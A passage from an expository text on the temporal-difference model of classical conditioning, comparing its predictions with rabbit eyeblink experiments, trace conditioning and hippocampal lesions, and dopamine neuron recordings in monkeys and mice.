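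Some of the conflict between experiments may come from timing. Sutton and Barto cite a 1980 study by Rescorla in which extinguishing the first stimulus (A) abolished the response to the second (B) if the two had occurred simultaneously, but not if one had followed the other. The TD model fits the sequential case. In the simultaneous case it gives B a strongly negative associative strength, because A's onset comes too early to strengthen B and A's end then weakens both. Animals nevertheless acquire a positive response to B. Sutton and Barto explained this with separate links from B to A and from A to the US, and acknowledged that these links lay outside the model.

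Craddock, Wasserman and colleagues, in *Associative structure of second-order conditioning in humans*, say that the effect of extinction often depends on this difference in timing. They tested whether, after simultaneous pairings, presenting the first stimulus alone brings the second to mind, so that the second loses strength in its absence. Even if it does, this would not explain the results with pigeons, because their blue light always ended before the next stimulus began.

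### An earlier stimulus escapes blocking

The TD model makes a second prediction because it lets one stimulus reinforce another. Suppose a rabbit has learned that stimulus A signals a shock, and the experimenter then adds a new stimulus, X, that starts before A and lasts until the shock. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, A blocks X because A already predicts the shock. Under the TD model, X gains strength from the onset of A, before the shock arrives, so A does not block it. A then loses strength, even though the shock still follows it every time.

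In the calculation, X is present alone in the first moment of each trial and together with A in the second, and then the shock comes. With the same settings as before, X starts at 0 and A at 1. The onset of A raises X to 0.18. The combined prediction for the shock is now 1.18, which is too high, so the shock produces an error of −0.18 and each stimulus loses 0.036. On every trial, X gains at the onset of A, and then both lose at the shock. After five trials X is at 0.49 and A at 0.71, and after 20 they are at 0.84 and 0.19. They end at 0.9 and 0.1.

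Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham (1987), in *Temporal primacy overrides prior training in serial compound conditioning*, tested this prediction as it follows from the 1981 model. They measured movements of the rabbit's third eyelid, which closes when a weak shock reaches the skin near the eye. In their first experiment, 16 rabbits trained for four days with A, which lasted half a second and ended with the shock, while 16 others stayed in the chambers without stimuli. All 32 then had 12 days of training with X and A paired, 60 trials a day. For half of each group, X lasted two seconds and overlapped with A. For the rest, X lasted half a second and ended one second before A began.

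A second experiment varied this gap and added a group that continued to receive A alone. The table shows the percentage of A-alone tests in which the pretrained rabbits responded.

| Timing of X | Response to A when X was first added | Response to A after 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| X overlaps A | 77% | 53% |
| X ends 1 second before A (first experiment) | 81% | 40% |
| X ends as A begins | 75% | 8% |
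| X ends 1 second before A (second experiment) | 83% | 49% |
| X ends 2 seconds before A | 90% | 81% |
| X never added | 93% | above 90% |

A did lose strength, as predicted, although the shock had followed it throughout. Neither the Rescorla-Wagner rule nor the theories in which attention changes with experience can readily explain this, since none of them implies that a well-trained stimulus should lose strength while it still predicts the shock. Kehoe and colleagues also argue that the loss did not occur merely because A sounded or looked different without X, since the rabbits had first learned about A on its own.

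Sutton and Barto wrote that the experiment had "tested and confirmed" the prediction, but Kehoe and colleagues claimed only a partial confirmation. In simulations of the 1981 model, A lost strength only when X and A overlapped, but in the experiment the largest loss came when X ended as A began. Kehoe and colleagues suggested that the animal's internal signal for X outlasts X and fades over about two seconds, which would also explain why the loss shrinks as the gap between X and A grows. The TD model's eligibility trace would not be enough to explain a loss without overlap. It lets X's strength change after X has ended, but it adds nothing to the prediction at the time of the shock, and A loses strength only if that prediction is too high. The modeller would have to make the signal for X last longer.

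The responses to X did not fit well either. In the model, nothing impedes learning about X, but the pretrained rabbits responded to X less than the others. With the gap, their responding never rose above 20 per cent, whereas the rabbits without pretraining reached 42. With the overlap, the difference was only about 8 percentage points. No group responded strongly during X. Sears, Baker and Frey (1979), in *The eye blink as a time-locked response*, found that rabbits time the blink closely to the moment when they expect the US, which can hide what they have learned about an earlier stimulus. This may explain the low responding in general, but not why pretraining lowered it further. Kehoe and colleagues proposed that a trained CS might produce slower learning than a shock, which would delay the growth of responding to X.

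Pretraining also had a more lasting effect than the calculation above predicts. After 720 trials with the overlapping stimuli, the pretrained rabbits still responded to A on 53 per cent of tests, compared with about 5 per cent for rabbits without pretraining. In the calculation, X and A end at 0.9 and 0.1 whatever values they start from, so pretraining should eventually make no difference. A slow learning rate can hardly explain this difference, because 240 trials had been enough to train A initially.

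### Longer chains

The TD rule also applies to chains of more than two stimuli. If C comes before B, B before A, and A before food, then A gains value from the food, B from A, and C from B. With one moment for each stimulus and the same settings, only A gains value on the first trial. B begins to gain on the second trial and C on the third. The values of A, B and C eventually reach 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Updating each stimulus requires only the value of the next one, so C can come to predict food without any memory that spans the interval between them. Sutton and Barto showed a related effect in a simulation. When they filled an empty gap between a CS and the US with a second stimulus, the model learned about the first CS faster and to a higher level, as animals do.

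The chains that Birch and colleagues have in mind link stimuli and actions. The TD model produces the behavior without these links, using a list of separate values that does not show that C leads to B. A learner would need the links to work out that C is worth less once A has lost its value, and the extinction test checks for this adjustment.

Without food at the end of the chain, value drops quickly from one stimulus to the next. If the experimenter pairs B with an unrewarded A and stops when B's value peaks, B has a value of 0.37. Pairing C with an unrewarded B can then raise C to 0.14 at most, and a fourth stimulus can reach only 0.05. Discounting explains little of this drop. Even with γ = 1, B would peak at only 0.41, because A extinguishes during its pairings with B. Pavlov also found that chains were short. He obtained third-order conditioning with electric shock but not with food,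 and fourth-order conditioning with neither. In the model, a stronger US raises every value in the chain, which may explain why shock produced one more order of conditioning than food did. If the experimenter keeps A at full strength with separate food trials, B can get close to 0.9 and C close to 0.81.

Discounting matters more when the stimuli are long, because γ applies to each moment rather than to each link. Sutton and Barto let each moment stand for 0.05 seconds and used γ = 0.95, chosen to match the rabbit's eyelid response. At that rate, a US two seconds away counts for about 13 per cent of its full value. For the pigeons' six-second white light and four seconds of grain, the discounted sum would be about 0.04 when the light came on, compared with nearly 20 just before the grain arrived. Yet the birds learned about a blue light that came before the white one. A modeller would have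 to raise γ or lengthen the moments to fit them. Sutton and Barto note that the effect of timing varies widely between species and responses, so we shouldn't expect a model with the rabbit's settings to fit the pigeon.

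## Trace conditioning and the memory given to the model

When one stimulus follows another, the TD model passes value back from the later stimulus to the earlier one. In trace conditioning, the gap between the CS and the US contains no stimulus to pass value through. Suppose a light lasts for one moment, an empty moment follows, and then a puff of air arrives. Without an eligibility trace, the light never gains strength. When it goes off, no puff has come and the empty moment predicts nothing, so the error is zero. When the puff comes, the error is 1, but no stimulus is present to gain strength.

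Animals learn across the gap between the end of a stimulus and the outcome that follows, so something in them must outlast the stimulus. A model needs something that does the same job, and the modeller supplies it through the choice of eligibility trace and stimulus representation. The stimulus representation is the set of internal signals through which a model registers a stimulus and the time since it occurred.

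### Eyelids, intervals and the hippocampus

Much of the evidence comes from the rabbit's third eyelid, or nictitating membrane. *Retarded Learning in a Rabbit Model of Metabolic Syndrome* describes a typical apparatus. The rabbit sits in a box in a quiet chamber, facing a loudspeaker and a lamp, and a tube 5 millimetres from its cornea delivers a puff of air. A hook and lever connect a nylon loop in the eyelid to a sensor, which a computer reads every 5 milliseconds, so the experimenter can see whether a response occurs and when it begins and peaks.

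Researchers measure the interval from the start of the CS to the start of the US. Balkenius and Morén used several rabbit studies from the 1960s to put the best interval at about 250 milliseconds, with learning declining roughly exponentially at longer intervals. Whatever the interval, the response tends to come slightly before the US.

The length of the interval also affects how precisely the animal times its response. In a 1968 experiment, Smith gave rabbits 110 trials a day for ten days, with various intervals and three strengths of shock. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* reports that the rabbits' responses peaked earlier and within a narrower range of times when the interval was shorter. A stronger shock made the responses larger but did not change their timing. The response curves are averages, and Smith warned that averaging made the peak look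 later than it was in individual responses.

Trace and delay conditioning depend on partly different brain structures. The essential circuit for delay conditioning is in the cerebellum. According to *Hippocampal Non-Theta-Contingent Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, destroying one small nucleus there abolishes the learned blink, but the animal still blinks at the air puff. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, matters more for trace conditioning. *A computational model of hippocampal function in trace conditioning*, by Ludvig, Sutton and colleagues, summarises experiments in which animals with hippocampal damage were very poor at trace conditioning but learned normally in delay conditioning. This contrast holds only at medium intervals. At about 300 milliseconds, the damage hardly affected trace conditioning, and at more than 1,000 milliseconds it impaired delay conditioning too.

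The hippocampus's role in conditioning may depend on the difficulty of the task as well as the gap between CS and US. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *Reevaluating the Role of the Hippocampus in Delay Eyeblink Conditioning*, found that hippocampal damage slowed delay conditioning in guinea pigs when the CS was a soft tone, but not when it was loud. The hippocampus is also active when it isn't needed. *The little brain and the seahorse* describes neurons there that fire during the CS after ordinary eyeblink conditioning, and notes that damage to cerebellar nuclei nearly abolishes this activity. These results suggest that if the hippocampus bridges the gap in trace conditioning, as one theory holds, it does not do so independently of the cerebellum.

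### One signal for each stimulus

The simplest representation, the presence representation, gives each stimulus one signal that is 1 while the stimulus is present and 0 otherwise. With this representation, only the eligibility trace can connect the CS with the US.

The fraction d of the trace that survives each moment is usually the discount factor γ multiplied by a number λ between 0 and 1. This λ is unrelated to the one in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. If γ and λ are both 0.9, the trace keeps 0.81 of its level at each moment, and after ten moments 0.81¹⁰, or about 0.12, of its starting level remains. A CS that lasts one moment therefore gains about an eighth as much on its first trial as it would have if the US had followed at once.

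The gap also reduces the strength of the CS. When the CS ends before the US arrives, the prediction drops from V to 0, which gives an error of −V while the trace is at its highest. Over a trial, the CS gains η × 0.12 from the US and loses η × V when it ends, so its strength settles at 0.12, below its correct discounted value of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The model would reach 0.35 with λ = 1, because the trace would then fade as fast as later rewards are discounted.

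In delay conditioning, the CS stays on until the US comes. The table shows the value at which the strength of the CS settles in each of the two procedures, with γ = λ = 0.9 and a US magnitude of 1.

| Moments between the first moment of the CS and the US | Trace (CS lasts one moment) | Delay (CS lasts until the US) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

In the model, as in animals, associative strength falls as the interval between CS onset and US onset grows, and it falls faster in trace conditioning than in delay conditioning. The model also produces no learning when the CS and US start together, because the CS has not yet left a trace when the US arrives.

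The rabbit's curve first rises to a peak near 250 milliseconds, and the model can reproduce this too if the CS lasts several moments. With the same settings, a CS four moments long settles at 0.28 if the US comes one moment after the CS starts, because the trace is still small and the CS then stays on with no further US. It settles at 0.85 if the US comes just as the CS ends, and at 0.56 if two empty moments separate them. If each moment is 50 milliseconds, the model's peak is at 200 milliseconds, but a longer or shorter CS would move it. Balkenius and Morén, who ran Sutton's own program, noted that the TD model's interval curve follows from its learning equations. In Klopf's rival model, the modeller chooses a series of constants to match the rabbit's curve.

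The presence representation does much worse on the timing of responses. Ludvig, Sutton and Kehoe (2012), in *Evaluating the TD model of classical conditioning*, trained the TD model with the US 25 steps after the start of the CS, using γ = 0.97 and λ = 0.95. Because each stimulus had only one signal, the model had only one strength to adjust for the CS, and its prediction of the US stayed almost constant while the CS was on. A rabbit's eyelid, by contrast, closes gradually and is most closed near the time of the US.

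The mismatch is more serious in trace conditioning. Siegel and colleagues' mice closed their eyes most fully about a quarter of a second after the light went off. With the presence representation, the model predicts the puff only while the light is on. A separate rule for turning predictions into movement could delay the response, but the delay would have to change with every interval.

### A signal for every moment

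The complete serial compound avoids this problem by giving each moment after a stimulus starts its own signal. The first signal is on only during the first moment, the second only during the second, and so on, as if the animal had a perfect clock that started with the stimulus. Each signal has its own strength, so the model can learn to predict little at the start and more near the US.

Modellers differ on when the series of signals stops. If it stops when the stimulus ends, the gap has no signals, as before, and learning across it depends entirely on the eligibility trace. If it continues through the gap, each empty moment has its own signal, and trace conditioning becomes repeated second-order conditioning. With ten empty moments, γ = 0.9, a learning rate of 0.2 and no eligibility trace, the error at the US on the first trial raises only the value of the last signal before it, to 0.2. On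 the second trial, that signal reinforces the one before it, whose value rises to 0.036. Value moves back one moment per trial and reaches the first signal on the eleventh, when that signal gains less than a hundred-millionth. The first signal needs a little over 50 trials to reach half its final value of 0.35.

An eligibility trace with λ = 0.9 makes this much faster, because the first signal then gains 0.024 on the first trial. The final value here is 0.35 with or without the trace, because the loss at the end of the CS doesn't occur when the next moment has its own prediction.

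In Ludvig and colleagues' simulation with this representation, the prediction rose exponentially from the start of the CS and reached 1, the full strength of the US, exactly when the US was due. This is much closer to the eyelid data. It also fits Siegel and colleagues' observation that mice closed their eyes further over several sessions of training while the time of the peak did not change significantly. In the model, the peak occurs at the time of the US from the first trial, and training makes it higher.

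The model's timing is too precise, however. With γ = 0.97, the prediction passes half its full height about 23 steps before it peaks, whether the interval is 50 steps or 100, whereas Smith's rabbits were less precise at longer intervals. Each signal is also entirely separate from its neighbours, so learning about one moment does not generalise to the next. And if the series continues through the gap, the model learns trace and delay conditioning equally fast and well, although animals usually find trace conditioning harder. Ludvig and colleagues called the representation a "useful fiction" because it shows how the learning rule behaves when the representation hardly limits it.

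### Broad, fading signals

Microstimuli fall between these two representations. Each stimulus sets off a series of overlapping internal signals, with later signals weaker and longer-lasting.

Ludvig and colleagues produced them from a single fading number in their hippocampal model, which dates from 2008. When a stimulus starts, a memory of it jumps to a height y of 1, and then it loses 1.5 per cent of its height every 10 milliseconds. The model has m detectors for each stimulus, and each is most active when the memory is near a particular height. The activity of detector i is

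x(i) = y × exp(−(y − i/m)² / 2σ²) / √(2π)

where σ = 0.08 sets the range of heights to which it is sensitive. As the memory fades, it passes through the range of one detector after another. The fall from 0.9 to 0.8 takes 78 milliseconds, but the fall from 0.3 to 0.2 takes 268, because the memory loses height more slowly as it gets lower. The later detectors therefore stay active for longer. They are also less active, because of the multiplication by y.

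These signals bridge the gap because they are still active when the US arrives. If the US comes 500 milliseconds after the start of the CS, the memory has a height of 0.47, and the detectors for heights around 0.47 are active. The prediction error at the US changes their strengths directly. On the next trial, the same detectors become active at about the same time and produce a prediction shortly before the US. The eligibility trace contributes little over this interval. In this model γλ is about 0.92 for each 10 milliseconds, so a signal's trace falls to under 2 per cent of its initial value after half a second.

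In the 2012 simulations, microstimuli gave a less regular curve than the serial compound during training, but after 200 trials the curve was close to the same exponential rise. Microstimuli should also produce the blurring at longer intervals, since the later ones are broader. The effect of shock strength in Smith's data follows from the learning rule under any of the three representations. Doubling the size of the US doubles every learned strength, so the prediction curve becomes twice as high but its peak doesn't move.

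Ludvig and colleagues' curves show predictions, though, and the TD model itself has no rule for turning a prediction into an eyelid movement. Other models can fit the same data with a different memory. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* simulates Smith's curves with a hippocampal timing mechanism. Its model needed 20 training trials where Smith's rabbits had 1,100, a difference the paper attributes to a living animal's distractions and other knowledge.

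### Simulating a damaged hippocampus

To simulate hippocampal damage, Ludvig and colleagues made the memory fade about twice as fast, losing 3 per cent of its height every 10 milliseconds. After 500 milliseconds it has fallen to 0.22, which the normal memory reaches only after a second. After a second it is at 0.05, and the late detectors barely respond. Each stimulus also has a presence signal, which the damage does not affect.

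The simulations ran trace and delay conditioning at three intervals, with and without damage, for 500 trials each. The CS lasted 50 milliseconds in the trace version and until the US in the delay version. All other settings stayed the same. The table compares the effect of the simulated damage with the effects in animals that the simulations were meant to explain.

| Interval | Delay conditioning in the damaged model | Trace conditioning in the damaged model | Animals with hippocampal damage |
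|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | Little effect | Small early deficit, soon gone | Little deficit in trace at about 300 ms |
| 500 ms | Minor deficit | Large drop, mostly early in training | Trace impaired, delay spared |
| 1,000 ms | Severe deficit | No learning | Delay also impaired above 1,000 ms |

The learned strengths explain the difference. In normal delay conditioning, the model gives the presence signal a large positive strength, since the CS is still on when the US arrives. It also gives the early microstimuli large negative strengths, which hold the prediction down until later in the CS. Damage leaves these signals in place. In trace conditioning, the presence signal ends before the US arrives, so the prediction depends mainly on the late microstimuli, which damage removes.

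Changing a single number in the model produces the whole pattern, which is impressive. But Ludvig and colleagues designed the model to explain this pattern, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be. The model also has no term for loudness, so as it stands it cannot explain the guinea pigs' trouble with soft tones.

Ludvig and colleagues did make two new predictions. One concerns a CS that stays on well past the US, so that the presence signal no longer marks the time of the US. In their simulation with a CS three times as long as the interval, the results were indistinguishable from trace conditioning. Hippocampal damage should therefore impair learning with such a CS as much as it impairs trace conditioning, even though there is no gap. This would be a good test, because a theory in which the hippocampus only bridges gaps predicts no impairment.

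The other prediction is that animals trained before the damage should respond too early afterwards, because the faster memory reaches each height sooner. Some older studies had reported extra early responses in damaged animals, but none had tested the prediction rigorously. *Infusions of scopolamine in dorsal hippocampus reduce anticipatory responding* describes related work by Tam and Bonardi on rats learning to expect food. Rats with hippocampal damage still learned the trace task, but they responded earlier than the controls, as if they underestimated the wait. This supports the general idea, though the effect lasted only for the first half of training and the model's prediction was about animals that had already learned. In the scopolamine study itself, which used a drug to interfere with the hippocampus, rats responded less during a 10-second gap but showed no sign of impaired timing.

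### Where the memory comes from

The learning rule is the same under all three representations, but the results differ greatly. With the presence representation the model makes no prediction during the gap, with the serial compound its timing is too precise, and with microstimuli it can imitate the effects of brain damage. *A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* accordingly lists the TD model with a serial compound and the TD model with microstimuli as two separate theories of timing, and notes that TD's developers did not set out to explain timing. The rule assigns credit to whatever signals are available when an error occurs, so it can link events across a gap only if the modeller has supplied a clock or a memory.

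The model's results also depend on the form of that memory. Ludvig and colleagues found that another set of fading signals, from an earlier model by Grossberg and Schmajuk, worked about as well as theirs. A third set, with a different mathematical shape, tended to fail because the model learned long intervals too slowly compared with short ones.

The modeller also has to decide how long the memory lasts. The rats in *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Encodes the Trace Period during Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning* made more head entries as the wait for food went on, even with a 55-second gap, though they made few overall. With the settings used for the eyeblink, the memory would be below a millionth of its starting height by the time food arrived after the shorter, 5-second gap. A slower decay would solve this, as would several memories that fade at different rates, an alternative Ludvig and colleagues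 considered. Either way, the modeller sets the range of intervals, unless the model is a network that learns what to remember.

One can reply that animals don't learn their memory either. A rabbit inherits a nervous system in which a tone leaves activity for half a second, and the lesion experiments suggest that the hippocampus is important for this. On this view, a modeller who supplies microstimuli does for the model what evolution did for the rabbit, and we don't discount the rabbit's learning because its memory was inherited.

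This is a good answer to the charge that the modeller has cheated, so the built-in memory is no reason to deny that the TD model shows trace conditioning. It is less helpful to anyone who, like Ginsburg and Jablonka, wants trace conditioning to be a sign of something complex, because one fading number and a set of detectors are enough to produce it when there is a single brief tone and nothing between the tone and the puff. Whether people must also be aware of how the tone and the puff are related is a separate question.

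Outside the laboratory, gaps are rarely empty, and a fading memory favors whatever happened most recently. Suppose an irrelevant click comes halfway through a gap of ten moments. With γ = λ = 0.9 and one signal for each stimulus, the click's eligibility trace is at 0.35 when the puff arrives and the tone's is at 0.12, so the click gains nearly three times as much as the tone from the first puff. The model can correct this only with further trials in which the click occurs without the puff, or the tone without the click. An animal that learned about the tone in very few trials despite such clicks would be better evidence of a more elaborate memory than one that learned across silence.

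## Dopamine recordings compared with the temporal-difference error

Sutton and Barto built the TD model to explain behavior, and its error was at first only a term in an equation. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that the firing rate of dopamine neurons in the monkey midbrain rises and falls much as the error does. These neurons release the chemical messenger dopamine in the striatum, the frontal cortex and other areas involved in motivation and action.

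### Juice, a light and a missing reward

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys with the predictions of the TD model. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared. The neurons now fired their burst at the light, and the juice no longer affected them. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below its resting rate when the juice would have come. This dip came more than a second after the light, with no cue in between to mark the time.

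Each of these results has a counterpart in the TD error, δ = r + γV(next) − V(now). The table assumes that the juice is worth 1, that training is complete and that γ is 1, so delay does not reduce a reward's value.

| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | TD error | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice without warning | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Trained light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice after the light | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
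| No juice after the light | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so Schultz and colleagues assumed that it adds the error to a steady background rate.

The burst at the light supports the TD model in particular, because a Rescorla-Wagner learner would have the same errors at the time of the juice but none when the light comes on. A review, *Updating dopamine reward signals*, describes a stricter test, in which monkeys worked through a sequence of steps and the chance of reward rose towards the end. The expected sum of future rewards was therefore highest in the middle of the sequence. The neurons' responses closely followed the TD error calculated from that sum, whereas a rule that predicts only the next reward would give different errors.

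The timing of the dip depends on the stimulus representation. Schultz and colleagues used the complete serial compound, which has a separate signal for each moment after the cue, and acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps such a record. They also mention an experiment where a fully predicted drop of juice came half a second early or late. The neurons fired a burst at the juice in both cases, but their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. A model using the serial compound reproduces the responses to late juice. After early juice, however, its signals continue to predict juice at the usual time, so it produces a dip that the neurons did not show. A modeller can remove this dip by having the juice end the series, but the learning rule does not require that.

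The match is also limited to reward. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce these dopamine bursts, so the bursts can't be the error that trains the rabbit's blink or the fear of Kamin's rats. Other neurons may carry that error. Prediction errors also appear in the climbing fibres of the cerebellum, which eyeblink conditioning requires.

### Blocking in single neurons

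If dopamine neurons carry a prediction error, their responses should show blocking. Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, tested this in two macaque monkeys. They showed picture A before juice and picture B without juice. They then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y came before juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only after B and Y. They occasionally showed X or Y alone, without juice.

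The monkeys licked at the spout when they expected juice. In the tests, their median licking time was 0 milliseconds for X and 323 for Y. They looked at X as well as at the other pictures, so they had not missed it.

Of 85 dopamine neurons tested with both pictures, 39 responded only to Y, none responded only to X, 16 responded to both, and 30 responded to neither. In the model, X ends with a value of 0 and Y with a value of 1, because A alone still led to juice and B alone still did not. The table gives the neurons' behavior at the time of the juice.

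| Trial | TD error at the time of the juice | Neurons that responded |
|---|---|---|
| A, juice left out | −1 | 8 of 10 dipped |
| B, juice added | +1 | 11 of 13 burst |
| A and X, juice, early in training | 0 | 9 of 38 burst |
| B and Y, juice, early in training | +1 | 19 of 38 burst |
| X alone, no juice | 0 | 1 of 85 dipped |
| Y alone, no juice | −1 | 30 of 85 dipped |
| X alone, juice added | +1 | 3 of 3 burst |

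The responses change in the direction the model predicts in every row, but many neurons did not respond where the model has a full error. Dips may be undercounted because the neurons fired only 2 to 8.5 times a second. A cell that fires five times a second fires on average once every 200 milliseconds, so a short pause is easy to miss. The counts also leave out some neurons, because Waelti and colleagues tested only those that fired at unexpected juice, about 75 to 80 per cent of the neurons they found.

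These neurons fired more when juice was better than predicted and dipped when it was worse. This fits the signed error of the Rescorla-Wagner and TD models better than the attentional theories of Mackintosh and of Pearce and Hall, in which the size of a surprise may matter without its direction.

The 16 neurons that responded to X are harder to explain with the TD model. Of these, 13 had also responded to B before B was ever followed by juice. In the model, a burst at B means that B predicts juice, so unexpected juice after B should cause a smaller burst, but the juice still caused a strong one. Waelti and colleagues suggest that the response to B had spread from A because the two stimuli were similar enough for B to activate the neurons. In many cases, a dip immediately followed the burst. A TD model would produce that sequence if the monkey mistook B for A in the first tenth of a second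 and then corrected itself, since the prediction would rise and then fall back.

Waelti and colleagues made the pictures as different from each other as they could in shape, color and position. Soto's account of the failures to find blocking in rodents predicts blocking under these conditions, so the results in monkeys do not settle the dispute about how general blocking is.

### Did the burst move or jump?

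For many years, the most awkward mismatch between the recordings and the model appeared during learning. With a serial compound and no eligibility trace, the TD error should move back from the juice to the cue along with the value. But recordings had shown a shrinking burst at the juice and a growing burst at the cue, with nothing moving between them.

To calculate the size of the moving error, suppose a cue starts ten moments before the juice, with γ = 1, a learning rate of 0.2 and no eligibility trace. On each trial, the value of each signal moves a fifth of the way toward the value of the next.

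| Trial | Error at the juice | Largest error in between | Error at the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.30, two moments before the juice | 0.00 |
| 26 | 0.00 | 0.20, five moments before | 0.02 |
| 51 | 0.00 | 0.14, nine moments before | 0.56 |
| 101 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

These errors follow the binomial distribution. After n trials, the error j moments before the juice equals the chance of exactly j heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in five. The errors in a trial always add up to 1, so the travelling error gets lower as it spreads out. By trial 26, when it is halfway back to the cue, its peak is about a fifth as high as the original burst.

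An eligibility trace changes this. If the trace of every signal stays at full height until the juice comes, all ten signals gain the same amount on every trial. The error at the juice shrinks, the error at the cue grows by the same amount, and no error appears in between. A learner would behave the same way if it waited until the end of the trial and then corrected every prediction toward the total reward, which engineers call a Monte Carlo update. With a trace that keeps nine-tenths of its height at each moment, the second trial has an error of 0.80 at the juice, 0.08 at the cue, and no more than 0.02 anywhere in between. In a noisy recording, the error would seem to jump from the juice to the cue.

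So the early recordings were evidence against TD learning with short traces but provided little evidence about TD learning in general. Still, a gradual shift is the more distinctive prediction, and its absence had encouraged theories of dopamine that reject the TD account. In *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020) looked for this shift in mice. They gave thirsty mice an odor for one second, waited two seconds and then delivered a drop of water. A fluorescent sensor in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, glowed when dopamine was present, and an optical fibre collected the light.

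In all seven mice that were learning for the first time, the dopamine peak during the wait for water started late and moved earlier by about 4 milliseconds per trial. At that speed it would take about 750 trials to cross the three seconds between the start of the odor and the water, which helps explain why others had missed the shift. The peak also shifted in experienced mice, and faster, when an odor that had meant nothing began to signal water. With an unfamiliar odor the pattern was less clear, because the odor caused a small early burst and only a second, later peak moved.

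Movement can disturb this kind of recording, and mice lick more as they learn. But the licking peaked on average 877 milliseconds after the dopamine did, and its timing didn't shift. A red fluorescent protein that does not respond to neural activity showed no shift either. The method itself could also have produced the shift, since fluorescence changes more slowly than firing and blurs brief events together. Amo and colleagues checked this by blurring simulated errors in the same way. Blurring made a small shifting error easier to see, but it produced no shift when the simulated learner used a Monte Carlo update. The published version, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses mirrors the progression of temporal difference error* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022), reports the shift in the activity of the dopamine cells as well as in the release of dopamine.

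Amo and colleagues suggest that the shift may not occur in overtrained animals, which may use longer traces or stop distinguishing the separate moments of the wait. Value might then go straight to the cue. This is plausible, but it makes both a jump and a shift compatible with TD learning unless something else fixes the length of the trace. The speed of learning could do so, since a longer trace carries value to the cue in fewer trials.

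Earlier recordings in mice raise a related difficulty. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice* (2017) reports that the response to predicted water fell within a single session, as the mice began to lick in anticipation, while the response to the odor took weeks to develop. The paper argues that simple TD models do not easily explain this, because a single prediction ought to control both responses. The table above shows the same order of events, with the error at the juice nearly gone by trial 11 and the error at the cue only half its final size by trial 51. Dividing the wait into more moments would lengthen the delay further. In the meantime, the model puts the error between cue and reward, so one would expect to see something like the shift that Amo and colleagues found.

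### Errors that do not scale, and errors that do not cancel

If a cue is followed half the time by a volume of juice v, the model learns to predict v/2, and the juice causes an error of v/2 when it comes, so the TD error should grow in proportion to the volume. Gershman discusses a 2005 experiment by Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz in which the volumes ranged over a factor of ten, but the dopamine neurons' response to the juice hardly changed. In Gershman's version of the model, which combines TD learning with the Kalman filter, the neurons divide the error by the learner's uncertainty about the coming reward. That uncertainty grows with the volume, so the responses are about equal. Dividing the error this way helps an animal whose neurons have a limited range, but it also means that one can't work out the error from a neuron's firing rate without knowing the divisor.

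The low resting rate also leaves a neuron much more room to speed up than to slow down. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, showed how this affects recordings when rewards come only some of the time. With a chance of one half, the errors at the time of the juice are +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel on average. If the dips show up at only a fifth of their proper size, the average is +0.2. Errors that have moved back to earlier moments on later trials leave smaller positive averages there, so the averaged record climbs towards the time of the juice. Experimenters had seen such a ramp and read it as a signal of uncertainty that builds up within each trial. Niv and colleagues argued that the ramp comes from averaging and is not present in any single trial. Their explanation requires errors to move backwards, and direct evidence of this came 15 years later.

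Averaging doesn't account for every ramp. Mikhael, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The role of state uncertainty in the dynamics of dopamine*, point out that under conventional models dopamine should settle at its resting level during a fixed wait, but several studies have found it rising. For the TD error to rise, the prediction must grow faster than discounting alone would produce. If γ is 0.9 and the prediction goes 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, the errors are 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. Ordinary learning would shrink these errors toward zero, so something has to keep renewing them. Mikhael and colleagues propose that the animal's uncertainty about its current state does this. *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales* (Kim, Malik and colleagues, 2020) also treats both ramps and bursts as TD errors.

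### Many errors instead of one

Schultz and colleagues described dopamine neurons as fairly uniform, and in their model, the whole brain receives a single prediction error. The value learned from this signal is an average, which loses information about how the reward varies. A cue that always brings half a drop of juice and a cue that brings a full drop half the time both end at V = 0.5.

A population of learners can preserve the difference between a variable reward and a certain one with the same average if each learner weights positive and negative errors in a different ratio. When a cue brings a full drop or nothing with equal chance, a learner that changes its prediction three times as much after a positive error as after a negative one of the same size settles at 0.75, where increases and decreases balance on average. A learner with the opposite bias settles at 0.25. If half a drop then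 arrives, the first learner has an error of −0.25 and the second an error of +0.25. After the cue that always brings half a drop, all the learners settle at 0.5 and none has an error.

Engineers call this method distributional reinforcement learning. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in this way. Some neurons switched from a dip in firing to a burst at smaller rewards than others, and the researchers could recover roughly how the rewards had varied from the pattern across neurons. *Sniffing Shapes Dopamine Signals for Reward Prediction* (2026) reported that as mice learned about odors, their dopamine neurons came to fire just after each inhalation. How far a neuron's timing moved predicted how optimistically or pessimistically it encoded value.

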